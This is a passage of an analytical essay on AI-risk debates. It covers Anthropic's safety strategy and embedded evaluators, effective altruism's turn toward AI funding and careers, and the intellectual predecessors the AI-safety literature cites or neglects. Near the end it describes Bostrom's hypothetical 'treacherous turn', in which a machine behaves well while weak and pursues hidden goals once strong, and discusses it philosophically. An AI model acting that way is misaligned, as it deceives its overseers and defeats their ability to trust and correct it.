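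Amodei had expected such charges. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he listed AI companies themselves among the dangers, right after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. His practical answer is the embedded evaluators, work that METR began at Anthropic in the autumn. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The evaluators answer part of the complaint about unverifiable pauses. They don't answer Karpf, because evaluators who can report a broken promise still have no power to decide what the company should have promised.

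### Whether building it yourself is safer

The physicists believed they had to build the bomb before Hitler did. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed this reason, but the work went on. When some physicists suggested stopping, Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the soon-to-be-founded United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspects the work really continued because of momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

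The claim that doing dangerous work oneself would make the world safer is central to Anthropic's account of itself. More came close to making this claim, but Berg's group never made it about their own experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how people build it. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

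Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can lead this other race only by also racing towards superintelligence, which draws its rivals into both. Suppose the other laboratories together have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful newcomer adds a 1 per cent chance. The newcomer makes the world safer only if its example lowers the others' risk to about 4 per cent or less, a reduction of a fifth. If competition from the newcomer first raises their risk to 7 per cent, its example has to cut that by more than two-fifths.

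Nobody knows the real figures, but there is some evidence of both effects. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did too, which is evidence that good practices spread. METR found that AI now speeds up Anthropic's own research, which is evidence of what the company adds to the race.

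## How effective altruism came to focus on AI

Effective altruism began as a movement to raise money to fight global poverty, but effective altruists later paid for some of OpenAI's early work. Many of them say they turned to AI by applying the same principles to new evidence. Some critics think the founders cared about AI all along and used the work on poverty to attract support. A few large donors and a new kind of recruit may also have shifted the movement's focus toward AI. The three explanations lead to different predictions about who changed their minds, when, and what became of the work on poverty.

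### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists compare causes by scale (the harm at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how much extra effort would help). They can give each a number and multiply the three to estimate how much good extra money would do.

Suppose a donor is choosing whether to spend $1 million on fighting a disease that kills 500,000 people a year or on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe (all the numbers in this example are invented). The world spends $1 billion a year on the disease and $100 million on AI risk. The donor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that money does very little to prevent it.

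| | The disease | AI, counting the 8 billion alive | AI, counting 100 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: expected lives lost | 500,000 | 80 million | 1 billion |
| Neglectedness: what $1 million adds to present spending | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Tractability: share of the loss that each extra 1% of spending prevents | 0.4% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Lives saved by $1 million | 200 | 80 | 1,000 |

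The donor should fight the disease if only living people count, but AI comes first if the donor also counts 92 billion people who might live later, which is fewer than have already been born. AI also comes first, even counting only living people, if the donor puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because spending on AI risk then saves 800 of them, four times as many as fighting the disease.

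Tractability is the least well-supported number in the AI columns. Researchers can test mosquito nets by giving them to some villages and not others and counting the children who survive, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant has prevented. If money is ten times less effective against AI risk than the donor thinks, the disease is the higher priority even with 100 billion people counted.

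### GiveWell's objections

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities get results. It became known for recommending a few charities that distribute mosquito nets or medicine in poor countries. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty.

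Donors repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute too. In an early blog post, GiveWell accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not think the Institute was a good use of donors' money. Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons at length on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would read them. He had three main objections:

1. The Institute wanted to design a machine with safe goals and then let it reshape the world. Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the theory first.
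2. The Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI could work in the same way, and that this would be much safer than letting it act.
3. The Institute expected a sudden jump to general AI. More specialised programs might change the world so much beforehand that its theory became useless. Karnofsky compared some of its work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

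He also doubted that the Institute was competent. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. When supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, he called this a Pascal's mugging. Yet he considered existential risk a promising area for donors and planned to investigate it further.

Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the wiki page *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones it had not yet answered clearly in writing. In the comments, Yudkowsky denied that designing a safe tool was much easier than designing a safe agent. A systems administrator wrote that when one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer with as little human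 input as possible, to save himself work. AI companies later did much the same with language models, which at first mostly answered questions and now also work as agents.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* why he now supported work on AI risk. Since 2007 he had wondered why so few experts worried about it. He had assumed they had good reasons, perhaps based on the difference between tools and agents. Then he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he no longer found the experts' lack of concern reassuring.

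He had also become less strict about evidence. He used to distrust any project whose organisers couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust. But when he read about the history of philanthropy, he found many people who seemed to have done great good mainly by thinking ahead. He still preferred projects with such feedback but no longer thought it essential.

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He called his change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. Mollie Gleiberman's working paper *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023) lists some of the grants that followed, including $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

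Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple later married, and Daniela and Dario Amodei helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky went to work in 2025. He was judging a field in which people close to him worked, though these ties don't show that he was wrong about AI.

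AI was still a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, titled after the name Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025, lists $336 million for AI safety out of more than $4 billion since 2014, or about 8 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide because the wiki is largely machine-compiled.

### Careers after 2025

80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, advises people on how to do good through their careers. From 2016 it ranked AI as the most pressing problem but still wrote about many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its staff thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that people had a better chance of influencing it before governments and companies settled the rules.

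It kept its old articles online, and its job board still listed jobs outside AI, though more selectively. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would leave other problems more neglected. It called the decision a bet that might fail.

A member thought the decision potentially justified but complained in *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* about a lack of openness and consultation. Another, who writes as untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to promise publicly to return to its broader work if investment in AI dropped below a stated sum or the models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. The organization lengthened its forecast in early 2026, and now thinks general AI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it did not change its strategy. The revised dates still fall within about a decade,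 so this is a weak test of whether contrary evidence would make it return to its broader work.

### What members think

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveys the movement's members every year or two. The survey is voluntary, and people who have left the movement mostly don't answer it.

In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. It was still first in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, which reports on 1,687 people who named at least one top priority. By 2024 AI had caught up with global health. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which had about 1,850 responses, about 35 per cent of respondents called AI a top priority and 30 per cent called global health one. Each cause was rated a top or near-top priority by about 70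 per cent.

Highly engaged members are more likely than less engaged ones to prioritise longtermist causes, such as AI and biosecurity. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, which about 3,500 people answered, 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13 per cent gave it only to nearer-term ones. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent.

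### Where the money goes

Effective altruist funding has shifted towards AI more slowly than opinion has. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that organisations in and around the movement directed about $1.2 billion to good causes in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025. Its rough breakdown of the 2025 money, made with the help of an AI model, puts global health at 50 per cent, catastrophic risks at 30 per cent and animal welfare at 10 per cent. Catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, had received about 20 per cent in 2024, so their funding rose from about $240 million to about $600 million.

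Several funders give mainly to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86 per cent of the $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025 went to AI. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. The total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving recently gave $50 million to Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety.

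### The same principles, new evidence

Many effective altruists changed their minds after joining, as we would expect if they followed the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 per cent of members had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 54 per cent, or nearly a quarter of all members, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

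Later changes also fit this explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, members rated AI higher although their average agreement with longtermism fell slightly, so a growing belief in longtermism can hardly explain the rise. More likely, many were reacting to ChatGPT and its successors. Even so, Pedersen and Moss found that members who accept longtermism give AI a higher priority than those who don't.

This explanation fits the earliest decisions less well. Karnofsky changed his mind about AI and 80,000 Hours ranked it first in 2016, when no program could write a convincing essay. Karnofsky's new evidence was largely about experts and why they were silent, and he had also changed his standard of proof. He still aimed to do as much good as possible, but the case for focusing on AI might still have failed by his 2012 standards.

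When asked whether its decision reflected a change in values, 80,000 Hours answered, "No – not at all." One way to check is to see what happens as AI risk becomes less neglected. Suppose spending on AI risk rises from $100 million to $1 billion a year and nothing else changes. The donor's $1 million then adds only 0.1 per cent. Even if we count 100 billion people, it saves 100 lives, and the disease ranks first again. People who follow the ranking consistently should therefore want it recalculated as spending on AI risk grows. But members gave research on ranking causes a lower priority in 2024 than in 2020. Arden Koehler, who has worked at 80,000 Hours, told a critic of its new strategy that she saw "some concerning signs" of people losing sight of the wider goal, and would like more of this research.

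### A Trojan horse

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She argues that the founders used an uncontroversial goal, saving lives in poor countries, to lead people towards a far more radical one. In her account, newcomers first hear about malaria and, as they become more involved, are told that the greatest good lies in the distant future and depends on AI. Like Gebru and Torres, she traces these ideas to the transhumanists of the 1990s.

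Gleiberman's best evidence is an appeal to donors that the Singularity Institute published in 2002, five years before GiveWell existed. The Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" and claimed that its work would bring the most good to the most people for a given amount of money. She also quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who argued in 2006 that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else, because over 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young. That year Ord and Bostrom published a paper defending human enhancement, three years before Ord helped to found Giving What We Can.

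The documents show that people close to what became effective altruism were already ranking causes by the good done per dollar and putting AI first, but not that anyone campaigned on poverty to disguise a focus on AI. In its 2002 appeal, the Institute also asked for money to build a superintelligence that would cure cancer and end hunger, so it was promoting AI as a remedy rather than warning of a danger.

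Gleiberman thinks the later warnings serve the same purpose. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues that they would win more support by focusing on making new technologies safe and sharing them fairly. She argues that admitting the dangers of AI protects its promoters from criticism, as a vaccine protects against disease, and makes AI seem inevitable. She points out that OpenAI, backed by effective altruists' money, set off a race to build larger models. That is a serious objection to the grant, but it doesn't show that the donors intended the harm.

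Karnofsky at first steered donors away from AI, which is hard to explain if the founders were using poverty as bait to draw donors towards it. He wrote in 2012 that withholding money from the Singularity Institute was probably better for its own mission than donating, and Open Philanthropy began to fund AI work on a large scale only years later. Gleiberman's account fits the rationalist community better, because AI had been its main concern from the start. It may partly fit Ord, though he knew Bostrom's ideas well and still spent years persuading people to give to the poor.

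### Funders and recruits

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell direct about 80 per cent of the movement's money, so a few people's opinions matter a great deal. When Karnofsky changed his mind about AI, AI researchers gained a funder with billions of dollars to give away. The new grants created jobs, which gave ambitious members a reason to take an interest in AI.

However, members rated AI higher between 2022 and 2024 even though funding for the long-term future fell, which suggests that they were not simply following the money. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. His foundation had committed over $100 million that year, mostly to longtermist projects. According to a reader's calculation under *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, grants for the long-term future fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while those for global health fell by 9 per cent.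 Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* suggests that the loss of funds may have affected members' priorities, which could help to explain why several other causes declined.

Recruitment alone doesn't explain the change either. If newcomers had brought the interest in AI with them, recent members should favour longtermist causes more than long-standing ones. Pedersen and Moss tested this by asking members how they would divide the movement's resources. The year of joining made no substantial difference, but highly engaged members allocated 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes on average, compared with 29.7 per cent among less engaged members.

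Members may come to care about AI as they get more involved, or those who already care about it may be the ones who stay and find work. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to distinguish these explanations. Influence seems to have run in both directions early on. Effective altruists helped persuade Karnofsky, and his grants then helped make AI a career for many of them.

### What happened to global health

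*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first claimed that AI was displacing funding for global health, but withdrew the claim after readers supplied missing figures. The totals for 2024 and 2025 support the correction. In 2024 about 80 per cent of $1.2 billion, or roughly $960 million, went to causes other than catastrophic risks. Even if all of that had gone to global health, it would have been slightly less than the $1 billion that global health received in 2025.

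In a discussion of *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a contributor recalls that Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2021 and tentatively planned to give $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023. It dropped the plan, partly because of FTX. But the support continued, and Jeremy Klemin of Coefficient Giving reported a further $175 million for 2026. *GiveWell Hits Record $418M in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) reports GiveWell's highest annual total so far, 20 per cent more than in 2024. GiveWell spent $53 million of this on urgent needs created by cuts in American foreign aid.

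This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement used poverty only to attract recruits. Gleiberman answers that effective altruists can point to their work in poor countries whenever someone criticises their work on AI. No doubt some do, but $1 billion a year is a lot to spend just to protect a reputation.

The shift to AI is much clearer in careers than in donations. Someone who has given GiveWell $100 a month since 2015 to buy mosquito nets may not have noticed any change. A student who asks 80,000 Hours how to fight malaria can still read its old articles, but will also be told that most of the very best careers now involve AI.

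## Which predecessors the AI risk literature cites

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who follows 80,000 Hours' advice. She reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, keeps up with debates on online forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She could do all this without coming across Ellul, Anders or Jonas. If the people who write about AI risk learned the subject this way, they can't have taken much directly from these older authors.

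Ahmed and colleagues call the people around AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four ways its members form and spread beliefs: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. A forum debate might prompt a forecast, which might then prompt a paper, without anyone outside the community taking part. The study covers only this community, so it can't show whether philosophers of technology are any less self-contained.

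The community's accounts of its own origins often don't go back far. For example, *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong discusses AI risk, says that alignment is not a new concern and that theorists developed its foundations over decades, but the three works it cites for this, by Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, date from 2001, 2008 and 2012. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about AI built an intellectual world outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One of those strengths is peer review, in which referees check whether someone has already made the same argument.

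### The claim to be nearly alone

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had seriously addressed existential risks. Hecker quotes this beside Bostrom's count of three books and one paper, and thinks both men were right only by the field's own standards, in that few people had done research meant to reduce the risk. But in Hecker's view Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had already seen the change that worries existential risk researchers, though they tried to understand it, while the researchers want to act on it. Hecker based this on a close reading of the field's books, papers and web pages, not on a count of citations.

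In 2013, Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 900 on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and reported the results in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, so the ratio was still about twenty to one. But they also found 7,166 papers on genocide, and 66,809 results for human extinction in JSTOR, a database mainly of the humanities and social sciences.

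The JSTOR figure is hard to believe as a count of work on extinction. It exceeds JSTOR's 43,926 results for genocide, and probably includes any article that contains both "human" and "extinction". The objection to Bostrom's narrow search terms doesn't depend on this figure, since someone writing about nuclear war in 1960 would not have used the phrase "existential risk".

Schuster and Woods think the field should have learned from research on genocide. Bostrom classed genocide as a disaster that is terminal for one people but not for humanity. Drawing on Arendt, they reply that people who commit genocide want to permanently change what a human being can be, which concerns everyone. They also quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse and forced relocation that others fear from climate change. Anyone who studies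 how societies recover from catastrophe has a practical reason to read about peoples who have had to recover from one, even though genocide is not the same as extinction.

### What "existential" used to mean

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, another chapter of the book, Schuster and Woods also complain that they have not seen an essay or interview in which anyone in the existential risk field discusses what "existential" means. Bostrom applies the word to humanity as a whole, but for philosophers such as Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, it concerned what it is like to live as a particular person who will die. These philosophers thought people had to make sense of their lives within that limit, whereas Bostrom hopes posthumans will overcome it.

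People can borrow a word without adopting the philosophy behind it, as physicists did with "work". The complaint is stronger if existential philosophers wrote about extinction, and Schuster and Woods offer two examples. In 1843 Kierkegaard imagined human generations following one another like leaves in a forest, with oblivion waiting for them all. This is a poor example, because his generations keep being replaced. A better one is the fable in an essay Nietzsche drafted in 1873, about clever animals who invented knowledge on a distant star and died when the star cooled. He concluded that when the human intellect is gone, "nothing will have happened". Nietzsche was thinking about human extinction a century before Parfit, and reached nearly the opposite verdict.

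### The names that do appear

A more direct test would be to check the notes and reference lists of the best-known books. The main ones to check are *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, *What We Owe the Future*, *Human Compatible*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their main texts, Bostrom quotes Good, Russell quotes Wiener and discusses Butler, and Ord draws on Schell and Parfit. It would take a systematic count to establish whether all five books omit Heidegger, Anders, Ellul, Jonas and Winner. Even a missing name would be weak evidence against influence, because an author can pick up an idea from someone who has read the original.

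Wiener is the predecessor that both supporters and critics of AI safety cite. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* also traces the fear that machines will dominate us to his 1960 essay.

Bostrom had more contact with philosophers of technology than Hecker's account suggests. His remark about three books and one paper appears to come from *The Future of Humanity*, his chapter in *New Waves in Philosophy of Technology* (2009). If so, he was telling the readers most likely to know of earlier work that there was hardly any. In the same chapter he proposed that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Winner had spent much of a book on claims of this kind. The editors evidently thought Bostrom's chapter belonged in their field, but that doesn't show he had read the field's older authors.

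In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom also looks well beyond his own circle. He goes back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and concludes that Nietzsche was mostly not a forerunner, because Nietzsche had personal growth in mind rather than technology. He also discusses opponents of human enhancement, including Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics. Kass acknowledged Jonas as an influence, so some of Jonas's thought may have reached Bostrom through Kass.

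Hecker's complaint that history plays little part in the field is also less true now. Moynihan worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and published *X-Risk* two years after Hecker finished the dissertation. But Moynihan mainly wanted to know who discovered that humanity could end. Answering that question means studying astronomers, geologists and Enlightenment philosophers more often than critics who thought technology had already escaped control.

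### What the reviews counted

Three teams have surveyed parts of the literature, though none set out to count references to the older philosophers. Bareis and colleagues reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed mostly technical research.

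| Study | Where they looked | What they kept | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareis and colleagues | Two databases of academic papers, September 2024 | 81 of 188 papers, after removing duplicates | Social and political perspectives are scarce |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences on AI and language processing, 2020–2025 | 6,442 of 102,329 papers | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group |
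| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | The same two databases, November 2023, plus papers found through references | 383 of 2,783 papers | Most work deals with faults in present systems |

At least two of the three reviewers on Bareis's team read each of the 81 papers. They found that authors usually treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none of the papers mentioned the investment, computer chips or politics on which this growth depends. One exception was a paper by Leggett, who argues that people have already built an uncontrolled superintelligence, the corporate market, which manipulates individuals better than any human could. This resembles Winner's account of large technical systems that create the needs they serve.

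The way Bareis and colleagues searched the literature limits what this finding shows. They looked for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed a sociologist who described the same dangers in other words. They left out blogs and other work without peer review, where much of the debate takes place. Their search was also too early to include Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about economics and politics.

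Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased software. They used keywords to label papers as safety, ethics or mixed, and only 9.5 per cent were mixed. The divide looks less sharp among individual authors, since 51 per cent of those with at least two papers had work with keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between AI safety and AI ethics depend on very few researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers generally collaborate. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected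 within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship isn't citation, since people can read one another without writing together. Their study is still relevant because they trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and AI ethics partly to critical theory and to science and technology studies, a field that Winner helped to shape. If they are right, the older critics of technology have successors who write about AI but mostly work with one another.

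Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead see AI safety as a continuation of the work of engineers who made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer. On this view, most safety research does not come from the work of Bostrom or Heidegger. The largest group of papers they found was about noisy or unusual data, which can make a program misclassify its input. This partly reflects their search terms, which included "robust", a word statisticians use for methods that cope with bad data. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the fear of superintelligence is much more prominent.

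### Why the gap exists

Philosophy's division into two schools may partly explain why Bostrom relied on Parfit for an idea about extinction that Anders had approached decades earlier. Heidegger, Arendt and Anders belong to the continental school, whose members interpret history and experience, often in difficult prose. Parfit, Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill are analytic philosophers, who prefer to set out an argument's premises and test them one by one. Many departments teach mainly one of the two.

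Schuster and Woods reject this explanation because an interdisciplinary field should discuss its central concept whatever school its members come from. That argument shows only that researchers should have crossed the divide. Schuster and Woods offer better evidence when they observe that Bostrom's essays on existential risk cite very few philosophers from any school, though he does quote Parfit at length. The divide also can't explain why people would overlook Winner, an American who wrote plainly about power companies and college examinations.

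Hecker puts more weight on the field's practical aim. Its researchers want to reduce dangers and persuade governments, and they can rarely learn how from history or political theory. The clearest example is Heidegger, who thought attempts to master technology only made the danger worse and took little interest in extinction as such. Hecker admits that Heidegger's philosophy therefore leads to an impasse for these researchers. Wiener, by contrast, described a problem that engineers could work on. Roytburg and Miller report a similar complaint about AI ethics today, that engineers often can't work out from calls for justice or inclusion what to change in a system.

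The AI risk literature's practical aim explains its neglect of Heidegger much better than its neglect of Helmer and Kahn at RAND. AI forecasters use methods that resemble Helmer and Kahn's, and would cite them far more often if they chose sources for their usefulness. Usefulness would also favor citing Jonas, who offered a rule for making decisions.

Money may have had some influence on which predecessors the literature cites. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) reports their argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. This might explain silence about corporate power, and so perhaps about Winner, but it is less likely to explain silence about Anders's Noah, because that story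 doesn't threaten anyone's profits.

Some predecessors are probably neglected for more ordinary reasons. Hecker had to translate passages by Anders because several of Anders's works had not appeared in English. People who learn a subject from a forum also tend to cite what others on the forum cite, which would explain the neglect of both Winner and RAND. This habit also suggests that an older author can quickly become familiar once a respected member of the community has read him, as Wiener did after Russell began to quote him.

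### Citations in the other direction

Academics outside the field were slow to read the AI risk writers too. Hecker found in 2018 that existential risk researchers borrowed methods from many disciplines, but hardly anyone outside the field discussed their results. In political science, Hecker knew of only two references to their theory, both passing mentions by international relations scholars.

John Searle, a philosopher known for arguing that computer programs don't understand anything, reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. A year later John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on law and technology, examined in detail Bostrom's warning about a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and pursues its real goal once it is strong enough. Danaher compared this with the view that evil is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons we can't see.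 If good behaviour might always be a trick, no test of a machine's behaviour could reassure us, and he thought that accepting this means giving up much of our ordinary reasoning about evidence. Bostrom's defenders can reply that we might look inside the machine instead of only watching what it does.

Since Hecker's dissertation, more philosophers of technology have cited the AI risk writers. Mark Coeckelbergh gave superintelligence a chapter in *AI Ethics* (2020), where he compares the fear of it with *Frankenstein* before turning to present problems. Shannon Vallor criticised longtermism in *The AI Mirror* (2024). Both are more interested in what such ideas reveal about our culture than in whether each step of Bostrom's argument holds.

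Critics sometimes misdescribe the people they cite. Bareis and colleagues write that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring AI existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen dismisses fears of that risk and wants AI to advance faster. They also define longtermism as the belief that future people's lives are more valuable than those of people alive now. Most longtermists say present and future lives are equally valuable, but that there could be vastly more future lives. A longtermist who notices these mistakes may stop reading before reaching the fair criticism that papers on AI risk rarely mention who pays for the chips.
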